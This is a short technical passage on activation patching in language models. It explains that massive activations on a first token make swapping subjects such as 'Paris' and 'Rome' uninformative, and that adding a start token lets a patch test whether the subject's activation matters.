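Even a patch within one model can mislead if the subject is the first token. When a prompt begins with "Paris" and has no start token, "Paris" usually develops the massive activations. After the layer where they appear, its normalized activation is almost the same as that of "Rome" in the same position, so swapping the two changes little, regardless of what the model has learned about either city. Adding a start token moves the subject to position 1 (counting from 0), where a patch can test whether its activation matters.
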